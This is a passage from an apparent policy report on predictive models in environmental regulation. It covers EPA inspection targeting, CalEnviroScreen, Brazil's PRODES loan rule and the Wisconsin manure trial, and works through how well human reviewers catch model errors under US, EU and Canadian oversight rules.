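Even a correct classification can go out of date. Suppose an agency gives its inspectors a list of 500 factories, each scored from 0 to 100 for its predicted risk of a serious violation, and tells them to use the list alongside their own knowledge. At first, the list is clearly decision support.

The first change is that the software fills next month's calendar with the 20 highest-scoring factories by default, to save time. Inspectors can replace any of them, but they now follow the model unless they make the effort to change the calendar.

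Then a manager who has to report on coverage of risky sites chooses a score of 70 as the cut-off for "high priority". A factory with 71 may be no more dangerous than one with 69, but only the first gets the label. Staff copy the label into plans and other databases, often without the score or any indication of how uncertain it was.

Next, the manager asks inspectors to give written reasons for skipping a high-priority factory. This is a sensible way to record overrides, but it puts pressure on inspectors to follow the list. If they follow it, they write nothing and a wasted visit can be blamed on the model, whereas if they skip a factory and there is an accident later, the explanation on file has their name on it. The agency could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where inspectors followed the list.

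After that, staff time shrinks. The Romanian timber reviewers described earlier each had 8,000 photographs to review per month. A reviewer who worked 160 hours and did nothing else would have had 72 seconds per photograph. With half as many reviewers, each would have had 36 seconds per photograph and the same formal power to reject a permit.

Some officials already say that agencies lack the resources for such checking. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said that cuts in staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was talking about IT tools, and a Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping humans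 involved. But an environmental agency that loses inspectors also has fewer people to check an AI system's work.

Finally, another organisation bases its own decisions on the category. An insurer might charge high-priority factories more, or a grant programme might exclude them. The agency that built the list may have no say in this and may not know about it.

Nobody in this sequence decides to give the model more authority, and the model never changes. OMB's memorandum partly addresses this problem by treating a major change in a system's context, scope or purpose as a "significant modification", which calls for reassessment. However, a system that started with the lower label has no impact assessment to revisit.

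### When another body uses the data: California and Brazil

In California, a map has come to direct public money. CalEnviroScreen, which the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment publishes, combines measures of pollution and of residents' vulnerability into a score for each census tract. The map would be only an informational tool on its own, but a 2012 state law, Senate Bill 535, reserved part of the revenue from carbon-permit auctions for disadvantaged communities and left it to the California Environmental Protection Agency to identify them. The agency did this mainly by designating the highest-scoring 25% of tracts. In 2016, Assembly Bill 1550 required at least a quarter of the auction revenue to go to projects located in designated communities.

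A tract just below the cut-off can still receive other funding, but its projects don't count towards that share, even if its air is as bad as in the tract next door. Officials still decide which projects get grants. For most tracts, though, nobody separately considers whether the community is disadvantaged, because the agency settled that when it chose the cut-off. The agency has softened the rule by designating some places, including tribal land, on other grounds.

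Brazil's National Institute for Space Research maps forest clearing from satellite images every year through a programme called PRODES, which was created to measure deforestation in the Amazon. In December 2024 the National Monetary Council, which sets rules for banks, adopted Resolution 5,193. It requires lenders to check PRODES data before granting certain rural loans. If the data show clearing on the property after 31 July 2019, the lender must refuse the loan unless the owner produces certain documents, such as a permit for the clearing or a technical report showing the detection was wrong.

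Some clearing is legal in Brazil, so a correct detection doesn't prove a violation, just as in the Wisconsin manure trial. But in Wisconsin a specialist had to establish the facts before a farm faced any consequence, while under the Brazilian rule the detection blocks the loan until the farmer provides evidence. This can be a good policy if it stops illegal clearing that inspectors would never reach, but it requires each detection to be more accurate than a national total does. In a total, false detections can partly cancel out missed ones, but a missed detection elsewhere doesn't help a farmer who is wrongly refused a loan.

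Neither case depends on advanced AI. CalEnviroScreen is a formula with rules that people wrote, so OMB's definition of AI would exclude it even if a federal agency used it. PRODES has long relied on analysts to interpret its images. The scores and maps gained force because laws and lending rules referred to them.

### Signs that a system has changed tier

An agency can look for most of these changes in its own logs. Three measures would be useful:

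- **Override rate:** the share of reviewed outputs from which staff depart.
- **Time per review:** how long staff spend on a case before accepting or rejecting the output.
- **Match rate:** the share of official actions that agree with the output.

A low override rate proves nothing by itself, because it depends on the model as well as the reviewers. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake. Then:

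override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An override rate alone does not show how well reviewers catch errors. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and careful reviewers override 18 of those and no correct ones, the rate is 1.8%. If 200 are wrong and inattentive reviewers override 18 of those and no correct ones, the rate is also 1.8%, but 182 errors get through instead of 2. A high rate is no more reassuring, since reviewers may be overriding correct outputs.

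To tell these situations apart, the agency has to find out how often the model is wrong. It could give a random sample of cases, including ones where staff accepted the model's output, to experienced officials who don't see that output. Their judgments won't be perfect either, but the comparison gives estimates of *e*, *h* and *f* that the override log can't provide.

The match rate also needs to be compared with how often staff would have made the same choices without the model. Suppose inspectors visit 95 of the 100 factories that a model recommends. If they would have chosen 70 of those 95 without seeing the list, the list probably changed about 25 visits. If they would have chosen 94, it probably changed about one. The measure also fails when staff see only the recommended cases, as in the Wisconsin trial.

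An agency can interpret review times more easily if it knows how long the evidence takes to read. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the typical review lasts 40 seconds, staff are approving the output without reading the file. If review times fall only slightly, staff may just have become quicker with practice. Logs of whether reviewers opened the original image or document would help the agency tell these cases apart.

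The strongest sign that a system is close to decision-triggering in practice, whatever its label, is a combination of three changes: the match rate rises well above the rate at which officials would make the same choices unaided, reviews become too short for the evidence, and sampling shows that staff accept errors they could have caught. These measures would not have revealed the change in Brazil, because the refusals happen at banks. An agency therefore also needs to keep a list of the laws, contracts and outside bodies that use its output.

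These measures are most useful if they start before a new tool arrives, since it is hard to reconstruct later how officials would have decided without it. EPA could do this in permitting. Its draft evidence plan for fiscal 2027 includes a study of how to use AI in permit decisions, which will compare the already automated parts of two permitting systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Evidence Plan Seeks to Review Use of AI in Permitting* (2026). The study could also record how long permit writers now spend on an application and how often two of them reach the same decision.

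## What happens when a model helps choose which sites to inspect?

In a US field test, researchers compared EPA's own choices of sites to inspect with those of a model that ranks sites producing large amounts of hazardous waste. Inspections of the model's highest-ranked sites found severe violations nearly twice as often as inspections of the sites EPA picked. The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which built the model with EPA, reports that the agency now uses it nationwide to help choose sites. This model is probably the hazardous-waste ranking that EPA classifies as high-impact.

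The sites are "large quantity generators", which produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month or more than one kilogram of the most dangerous kind. EPA and the states inspect them under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. An early project with EPA by Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme, described the agency as setting priorities by rules of thumb, based on inspectors' knowledge or government priorities.

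### From old inspections to a ranked list

The training data are records of past inspections. Each one includes whether the inspectors found a severe violation (the outcome) and facts the agency already had about the site (the features). *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) lists features such as the site's location, its industry and its record under waste, air and other laws. The data covered 15 years and thousands of variables.

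The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts sites by a series of yes-or-no questions. In Greenstone's simplified example, the first question is whether anyone inspected the site last year, and later ones are about past violations and how much waste the site shipped. Each tree learns from a different random portion of the data, and the forest combines their predictions into one score per site. The score estimates how likely an inspection is to find a severe violation, which is not quite the same as how much the site pollutes.

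An agency with a budget of 100 visits then sorts the sites by score and inspects the top 100. The budget sets the cut-off, so a site can drop off the list because other sites' scores went up, even if it is no safer than before.

The researchers trained the model on data from 2000 to 2013, had it predict violations in 2014, and compared its predictions with what inspectors found that year. Greenstone reported that using the model to choose sites would have increased the number of severe violations detected by 50% over EPA's usual practice.

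### Sites with no inspection record

That test has a serious weakness, because outcomes are recorded only at inspected sites. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* states in its abstract that the model's data represent only about 2% of sites. This creates selection bias if the inspected sites differ from the rest in ways the data don't record.

Suppose inspectors visit small metal-plating shops only after a neighbour complains. Most of those visits find a problem, so the records make small platers look very dangerous, and the model gives high scores to hundreds of shops that nobody has complained about. Testing the model against past inspections can't expose this mistake, because if its first choice for 2014 was a site that nobody visited that year, there is no result to compare with the prediction.

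The abstract doesn't explain what the 2% is a share of. It may refer to a much wider population of sites or to a narrower set of inspections. It probably doesn't mean that the other 98% of large generators have never been inspected. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) found that EPA and the states inspected 81% of 6,827 consistently large generators between 2020 and 2024.

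### The field test

EPA's staff weren't convinced by the historical results, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, so the lab proposed what it calls a horse race. The test started from all the large generators eligible for inspection in a given year. The model and the agency each chose their top sites, and inspectors visited both groups. Katherine Meckel, one of the researchers, described it as a multi-year test in which each side chose half of the sites, in a seminar abstract, Meckel (2019), in *Are Inspections Going to Waste?*

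The measure was the hit rate, here the share of inspections that found a severe violation. In October 2018 Greenstone gave preliminary rates of 22% for EPA's choices and 40% for the model's. At those rates, using the model's list would uncover 18 more severe violators per 100 inspections, but 60 of the 100 would still find no severe violation.

Several other figures have been published. ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting* (October 2022), a notice from a government-technology association, reported a 47% improvement without saying which test it came from. The table converts each published gain into severe violators per 100 inspections, using the preliminary 22% as the baseline.

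| Published gain | Where it comes from | Severe violators per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | EPA's own choices in the field test | 22 |
| 46% | Historical data, in the study's abstract | 32 |
| 50% | Historical data, in Greenstone and Meckel | 33 |
| 79% | Field test, in the study's abstract | 39 |
| 82% | Field test, in the lab's project pages | 40 |

The two field figures differ by less than one violator per 100 visits. Dividing 40 by 22 gives 1.82, so the 82% matches the preliminary rates, and the lab's project page presents it as "results to date". The 79% may come from a later or fuller analysis. The larger gap is between about 50% in the test on historical data and about 80% in the field. In the field, the model's list could include sites that inspectors would have passed over, and the historical data had no results for those. The field result was higher even though selection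 bias could have made the model look better on historical data than in practice.

The reliability of the result depends on the number of inspections, which is not in Greenstone's slides or the study's abstract. With 100 inspections on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 5 to 31 percentage points; with 500 on each side, it would be about 12 to 24. The team that built the model also ran the test, and it is unclear from the slides whether inspectors knew which side had picked a site. Inspectors may search a factory more thoroughly if they know a model flagged it.

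Sites that both sides chose also complicate the comparison. *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (Potash, 2017) proposes having both methods rank every site, setting aside the sites on both lists, and inspecting a random sample of the rest of the listed sites. Another design splits all the sites into two random halves, gives one to each method, and inspects the top 50 in each half. But the top 50 of a random half usually includes some sites that wouldn't have made the top 100 overall, so this design tests a slightly different list from the one the agency would use. The EPA test resembled Potash's design in that both sides chose from the full pool.

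If the methods are compared only on the sites their lists don't share, the difference in hit rates has to be scaled down for the overlap. Suppose the two lists of 100 share 40 sites, and the hit rate on the other 60 is 50% for the model and 20% for the agency. The gap is 30 points on those 60 sites, but only 0.6 × 30 = 18 points on the whole list. It is unclear from Greenstone's slides whether the 22% and 40% include shared sites. If they don't, switching lists would find fewer than 18 additional violators per 100 visits.

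Greenstone also applied the result to the roughly 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections that EPA carried out in fiscal 2017. It estimated that EPA could have found 214 more severe violators, or the same number with 535 fewer inspections. The 214 figure assumes that the 40% rate would hold across a list of 1,190 sites. Hit rates normally decline as you move down a ranking, so the figure is probably too high unless the test used lists of about that length.

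### Why the inspector general found far more violations

The Office of Inspector General's figures are much higher than a baseline of 22%. Inspectors found violations in 4,661 of 8,800 inspections of large generators between 2020 and 2024, or about 54% excluding inspections without a final outcome. For EPA-led inspections, the share was 76%.

Most of the difference comes from what was counted as a hit. The field test counted only severe violations, while the EPA Office of Inspector General counted any inspection that found at least one violation, even a minor one that may lead only to a letter or a phone call. The inspector general's closest equivalent to a severe violation is the "significant noncomplier" label, for a site that has exposed people to hazardous waste or probably will, violates the rules chronically, or departs substantially from its permit or the law. Only 395 of the 5,452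 inspected sites, about 7%, had that label. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 22% either, because it counts sites over five years, includes state inspections, leaves out California and may use a stricter definition.

The same figures suggest a problem with the training data. Among states with at least 50 large generators, the share of inspections that found a violation ranged from 26% to 90%. The inspector general didn't look for the causes, which could include real differences between industries. But if inspectors in some states record minor violations and others ignore them, a model trained to predict any violation would partly learn where the strict inspectors work. Training the model to predict only severe violations should reduce this problem, because inspectors have less discretion to overlook them.

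### Will inspectors follow the scores?

The field test compared two lists, and inspectors visited sites from both. In ordinary use, inspectors can ignore the scores. If they took half of their 100 visits from the model's list and chose the rest as before, and each half kept its usual hit rate, they would find 20 severe violators from the list and 11 from their own choices, or 31 in total. That would be a 41% gain over the old practice, instead of the 82% gain from using the model's list for every visit. Inspectors could also find more violators than they would by following the list alone if they used local knowledge to skip its weaker suggestions.

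A planned trial would measure how a model's risk predictions affect air pollution inspections. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project listing from a research network that funds randomised trials, describes giving the predictions to Clean Air Act inspectors in stages, so that researchers can compare inspectors who have them with those still waiting. The researchers estimate that the model itself could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations.

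They plan to survey and interview inspectors before and after to learn whether the inspectors' beliefs and strategies change and what stops them from using the scores. They also plan to use satellite data alongside administrative records. Satellite data could show whether pollution fell, whereas a higher hit rate shows only that inspectors found more violations. The proposal is from J-PAL's Winter 2026 funding round, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

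### Inside a regulator: the Wisconsin manure trial

The Wisconsin trial described earlier shows that a model can work and still disappoint the regulator using it. The model reduced 40,995 satellite images to 533 detections for the Department of Natural Resources. Staff screened the detections at their desks, followed up 123 in the field and confirmed manure in 64 cases, but only 11 of those were violations.

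Most of the other 53 were legal because of the rules' cut-offs. Staff attributed 23 to farms too small for the winter ban, and 27 to spreading before 1 February, when the ban begins. Three were legal for other reasons. Rothbacher and colleagues checked the 27 claims about dates against older satellite images and found support for at least 18.

The trial's hit rate was therefore 52% if a hit means finding manure on a field that staff followed up, but 9% if it means finding a violation. The department cared about violations, and it had to follow up about 11 cases to find each one. Complaints from the public normally lead it to one or two violations of this kind a year, so the 11 violations found in the trial were a large increase. Even so, staff doubted that the model was worth adding to their routine unless it could distinguish legal from illegal spreading. They saw some value in repeating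 the exercise every three to five years, because it started conversations with farms about the rules.

The Environmental Law and Policy Center, the advocacy group in the same trial, was more enthusiastic. Its volunteers found manure on 93 of the 284 fields they could see from the road. Legal spreading can still pollute a river, and the group wanted evidence of that to argue for stricter rules. Both views are reasonable, but an agency that buys such a tool for its detection accuracy may end up with evidence for the legislature instead of the enforcement cases it wanted.

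The desk screening worked well by one measure. Among the detections that passed it, those with low model scores were manure as often as those with high scores. But the researchers assumed that every detection the staff screened out was false, and a small overlap between the two trials suggests that some were real. The volunteers visited 24 fields that the model had also flagged to the department but the department hadn't followed up, and they found manure on eight. That is too few cases for a reliable error rate, and some of the eight may have been legal, but it shows that an agency can miss manure when it checks only the detections its staff select.

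### The choice of target moves inspections

The choice of what to predict also affects which communities get attention. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied this under the Clean Water Act in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*. The act covers more than 300,000 facilities. EPA and the states can inspect less than 10% of them in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). EPA had set a goal of halving the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance", its label for the most serious violations.

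The researchers trained two random forests on the same 27 features. The classification model predicted whether a facility's discharges would be bad enough for the label, and the regression model predicted how far they would exceed their limits. The researchers then compared equal numbers of top-ranked facilities from each model. The outcomes came from facilities' own discharge reports, so the data weren't limited to inspected sites but depended on honest reporting.

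About half of the facilities were on both lists. Of the facilities the classification model selected, 97% were in significant noncompliance, compared with 87% for the regression model. The regression list had worse polluters, with an average excess of 210 on the study's index, compared with 116 for classification. Its facilities were also in more densely populated places, where minority residents made up 19% of the population on average, compared with 16.7% for classification.

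More accurate predictions wouldn't remove this difference. When the researchers repeated the comparison using actual outcomes instead of predictions, 18.7% of the facilities selected by how far they exceeded the threshold were in areas flagged as environmentally vulnerable, compared with 13.5% of those selected by noncompliance status. The difference comes from the goal. If an agency wants to lower the noncompliance rate, a plant slightly over the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it.

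The shift of about two percentage points in minority share is modest and comes from a simulation, not from inspections. The regression target also may not be the right one. Benami and colleagues acknowledge that it treats a given percentage over the limit as equally bad for small and large discharges, although the harm may be very different. The hazardous-waste data show that counting inspected sites has the same problem. Kansas inspected 82% of its large generators, but the ones it inspected produced only 8% of the state's non-acute hazardous waste because inspectors hadn't visited the largest generator.

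Some of the effect on how inspections are distributed across communities arises before anyone trains a model. EPA's goal covered only facilities with individual permits, so even an accurate model couldn't direct inspectors to facilities under general permits, which cover many similar dischargers at once. States decide which kind to issue, and 42% of sewage treatment plants had general permits. Facilities with general permits were in areas with an average minority share of 24%, compared with 17% for smaller facilities with individual permits.

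### Feedback loops and random inspections

Selection bias can get worse once an agency starts using a model, because the model's choices determine the next round of training data. Suppose two industries, A and B, each have severe violations at 20% of their sites. By chance, past inspections found them at 25% of the sites inspected in A and 15% of those in B. The model therefore sends every inspector to A. As results come in, its estimate for A falls towards the true 20%. Its estimate for B stays at 15% because nobody inspects B, so the model keeps sending inspectors to A.

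Random inspections break this loop. If an agency sets aside ten of every 100 visits for sites drawn at random from the full list, some will go to B and correct the estimate. The random visits also show how many violators the model ranks too low, and a company with a low score can't assume it won't be inspected.

Choosing some sites at random means finding slightly fewer severe violators. If 40% of the sites the model chose and 10% of those chosen at random were severe violators, 90 targeted and ten random visits would find 36 + 1 = 37, compared with 40 from 100 targeted visits. But ten random visits a year provide little information. After five years, the agency would have made 50 random visits and found about five severe violators, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Agencies that share a model could learn faster by pooling their random samples.

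The random sample has to include low-scoring sites. *A Cautionary Tail* (2018) describes a field check of a model that Washington, D.C. used to predict rat burrows from residents' complaints. The team worried that some neighbourhoods complain less than others, so it had inspectors visit 100 locations. It chose only locations with predicted probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 to limit wasted visits. The visits could show whether high scores were reliable, but not whether the model missed burrows in places where people rarely complain.

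EPA's standard plan calls for inspecting 20% of large hazardous-waste generators each year, so that every site is visited within five years. Where a state follows that plan, a model's ranking mainly changes which sites inspectors visit first and which they revisit, and inspectors eventually collect new data even from low-scoring sites. Fifteen states had approval for alternative plans for at least one year between 2020 and 2024, and they inspected 65% of their large generators on average. A random sample would be most useful among the sites these states skip.

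Random visits are a poor way to find the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment in India that made some industrial plants more than twice as likely to be inspected. The regulator cited more of them for violations but was no more likely to identify plants emitting at least five times the standard. It therefore makes more sense to target most visits and choose a small share at random than to choose them all at random.

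Random inspections can also measure whether inspections prevent harm, which a hit rate can't. A hit rate works well for finding lead pipes, as in *ActiveRemediation* (2018), a study in Flint, Michigan, because workers can replace each pipe they find. But factories and restaurants can change their behaviour in response to inspections. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) found that hit rates rose after the city began using its model, both for routine inspections and for those prompted by complaints. The researchers had expected the rate for complaint inspections to stay the same or fall. More hits could mean that inspections were better targeted or that they were failing to deter violations.

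The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, allocated some of its inspections at random, so researchers could compare injuries at inspected workplaces with those at similar workplaces that weren't inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many, so an agency that can predict harm may not need to predict the effect of each visit.

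## Does human review catch a model's errors?

Human review reduces a model's errors only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. The main rules in the United States, the EU and Canada require human oversight of the systems with the most serious effects, but none specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

### What the law asks of reviewers

A memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires agencies that use high-impact AI to give the people who operate it "sufficient and periodic" training, which should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. Agencies must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", a phrase the memorandum doesn't explain further.

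Where practicable, agencies must add a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. For example, a permit tool could stop making recommendations when monitoring data are missing. The memorandum allows for cases where a person can't approve an action first because a safety mechanism has to act at once to prevent harm. The agency must still work out who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

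The memorandum also requires pre-deployment testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Those outcomes depend on the reviewers as well as the model, so it would make sense to test them together. But an agency could probably meet the requirement by testing the model alone.

The EU rule is more detailed but covers only high-risk systems, which leaves out most environmental uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a system that its overseers can understand well enough to know its limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or override that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the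 Commission's *Article 26* page. Only remote biometric identification requires confirmation by two people, with some exceptions.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for raising awareness, while the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Its causes include the organisation and working context as well as the software. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give an inspectorate more staff or stop a manager from rewarding fast approvals.

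Canada has the firmest rule about who decides, because its directive says a human must make the final decision at impact levels III and IV. In the 2023 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires specific points for human intervention at those levels, but lets a system decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. Training requirements range from none at level I to recurring courses at level IV, where the department must be able to verify that staff completed them.

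An officer who approves every recommendation within ten seconds might still count as the human who made the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, would make that harder to defend. It still requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV, but also requires people to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also have to record overrides and use them to identify problems. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* page lists better testing and monitoring among the changes.

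### When review reduces errors

As in the earlier formula for the override rate, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *f* the share of right ones that reviewers change by mistake. If *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, the error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the model's errors that get through, and the second is the errors that reviewers add. Review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Overriding a wrong output doesn't always correct it. Suppose a model estimates a factory's emissions at 40 tonnes when the true figure is 90, and the reviewer changes the estimate to 20. The override log records an intervention, but the file is still wrong.

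Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are wrong. Reviewers fix half of the errors, which leaves 50. They also change 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 errors. The total number of errors falls from 100 to 95. The table shows the results for other values.

| Wrong before review | *c* | *f* | Errors left | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 |
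| 100 | 80% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 100 | 30% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| 100 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 59 |

In this example, cutting *f* from 5% to 1% helps slightly more than raising *c* from 50% to 80%, because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones. Training that only tells reviewers to be suspicious could therefore increase errors. If it raised *c* to 60% but also raised *f* to 10%, there would be 130 errors after review.

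In the last row, the model is better and the reviewers are the same, but review nearly triples the number of errors. When 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers correct half of them, review helps as long as reviewers change fewer than about 5.6% of the correct outputs to wrong ones. When only 2% are wrong and reviewers still correct half, that limit falls to about 1%. An agency that upgrades its model therefore has to check whether its review still helps.

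In laboratory experiments, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*) found that people looking for a target in a series of images missed it more often when it seldom appeared. If the same is true of people reviewing model outputs, *c* would fall as the model improved and its errors became rarer.

Counting all errors equally can also be misleading. Suppose the 100 wrong outputs are all missed leaks, and each missed leak costs ten times as much as a needless inspection. If a needless inspection costs 1 unit, the errors cost 100 × 10 = 1,000 units before review. If reviewers catch half the leaks but needlessly send inspectors to 20% of the other 900 sites, the number of errors rises to 230, but their cost falls to 500 + 180 = 680 units. The agency would have good reason to keep that review if it could afford the 180 extra visits.

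### An estimate from the Wisconsin trial

The Wisconsin manure trial allows a rough estimate of how well human review catches a model's errors in environmental work. Staff followed up 123 of the 533 detections and confirmed 64. Volunteers found manure on eight of 24 fields that staff had left aside.

If that one-third rate held for all 410 detections that staff set aside, about 137 would be real and 273 false. The model would then have been wrong in 332 of the 533 cases, or 62%. The desk review would have reduced the errors to 196, or 37%, made up of the 59 detections that staff followed up without confirming manure and the 137 real ones they dropped. By this estimate, the reviewers removed 82% of the false detections but also 68% of the real ones.

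The estimate rests on only 24 fields, so the true share of manure among the dropped detections could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 53%. At the top of that range, staff would have thrown out more real detections than false ones, and review would have increased the number of errors. The volunteers' fields also weren't a random sample, and some of the 59 unconfirmed cases may have been manure that was gone by the time anyone looked.

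The review may still have been worth doing, because the department had few specialists and a desk check costs much less than a farm visit.

### How people use a model's advice

Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers had documented automation bias in settings such as aviation before current AI. It is less certain that officials defer to algorithms more than to other advisers.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. They may still have missed errors, because people can rely too much on both. But the results suggest that replacing a consultant's report with a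 model's score won't necessarily make officials more deferential.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This is an example of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to the problem.

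An average correction rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 small farms and 50 large ones as likely polluters. An inspector who thinks small farms are careless corrects 20% of the errors about small farms and 80% of those about large ones. Overall, *c* is 50%, but 40 small farms and 10 large ones remain wrongly flagged. An agency would have to calculate *c* and *f* separately for each group to find this disparity.

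A score can also change decisions without causing any factual error. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked members of the public to act as officials deciding on pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a risk score changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task it made them more cautious, so they approved less aid. A permit officer might react similarly, refusing more applications because the risk is a number at the top of the file while the project's benefits are described in prose further down. If the score is accurate, the error formula won't measure this effect.

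None of these experiments involved environmental decisions, and Green and Chen's participants weren't officials. The experiments also tested systems that produce predictions and scores, so the results may not carry over to systems that give written advice. Rystrøm and colleagues judged that 41% of the public-administration papers they sampled overgeneralized in this way, drawing broader conclusions than the systems they studied could support.

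Automation bias is even harder to show in a single case. Suppose an official accepts a low risk score for a chemical plant that later has a serious leak. The official might have made the same mistake without the score. To show bias, someone would need to know the right decision and what the official would have decided unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that many oversight decisions have no easily identifiable true outcome, which makes the AI Act's awareness duty difficult to enforce. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias.

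### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do harm because human oversight doesn't reliably prevent the harms of government algorithms. If oversight is unreliable, a rule requiring it reduces scrutiny of a system without making the system much safer. The rule gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed systems and lets them avoid accountability when something goes wrong.

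For example, a team at an environmental agency might propose a model that misjudges one permit application in ten. The agency's lawyers object, the team replies that an officer will check every recommendation, and the agency approves the project. Nobody measures how many errors the officer catches. Two years later, a bad permit that the officer signed comes to light.

Green's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that reviewers correct few errors or add many of their own. This varies between systems, and an agency can measure it. The second is that the promise of review leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected or improved. That is plausible, but an agency under pressure to save money might have bought the same system without reviewers. The argument is therefore strongest against agencies that rely on review without testing it.

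Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, has a different objection. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling says that terms such as "use case" and "human in the loop" can help people keep up with the technology but are sometimes a sleight of hand. *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, from the same series on the US administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, calls the "human in the loop" "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". It argues that AI systems can't make policy decisions that involve values, and that agencies should find it easier to say no to these systems. The National Law Review article on EPA attributes the passage to Dooling and predicts legal challenges over whether such a reviewer provides meaningful oversight.

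This objection would still apply if reviewers caught every factual error. There is no correct answer to how much water farms should get in a drought, so the error formula doesn't apply. If a model proposes an allocation and an official only checks the calculations, nobody in the agency has weighed the farms against the households. Dooling recommends that agencies let "algorithms into our loop, not the other way around". In a drought, that could mean officials first decide which needs take priority and then use a model to work out how each option would affect the river.

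### Why reviewers can still be worth having

Reviewers sometimes have information that the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers at a US child-welfare hotline who saw a risk score for each report. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and administrative records. Because the fault was accidental, the study shows how officials handled model errors in real cases.

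Environmental inspectors are often in a similar position. An inspector may know that a factory closed last month or that a new owner has replaced the filters before the database shows it. This is a good reason to expect a higher *c* from inspectors who know the sites than from central staff who see only the model's data. It also suggests that adding recent complaints, photographs and site notes to the review screen would help more than a longer explanation of the score.

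The other reply to Green is that officials also make mistakes without a model. In the hazardous-waste field test, EPA's own choices found severe violations less often than the model's did. The fair comparison is between officials alone, the model alone and the two together. If officials alone are wrong in 20% of cases, the model alone in 10% and the two together in 9.5%, the new system is much better than the old one. But almost all of the improvement comes from the model, so the agency shouldn't credit it to review.

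### Five ways to design a review

An agency can combine the following designs, which address different weaknesses. The evidence for them comes mostly from other fields or from reasoning about what each can measure.

In one form of review, the official records a provisional decision before seeing the model's output and can revise the decision afterward. This prevents the output from shaping how the official first reads the file, and it shows what the official would have decided unaided. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a version of this design among several that made people think before accepting an AI's advice. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did, though participants liked them less. Participants were choosing changes to meals, so the result is only suggestive for permits or inspections. The main drawback is that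 the official does the whole job before getting any help. The design also doesn't help officials find a study that the model ranked too low for anyone to open.

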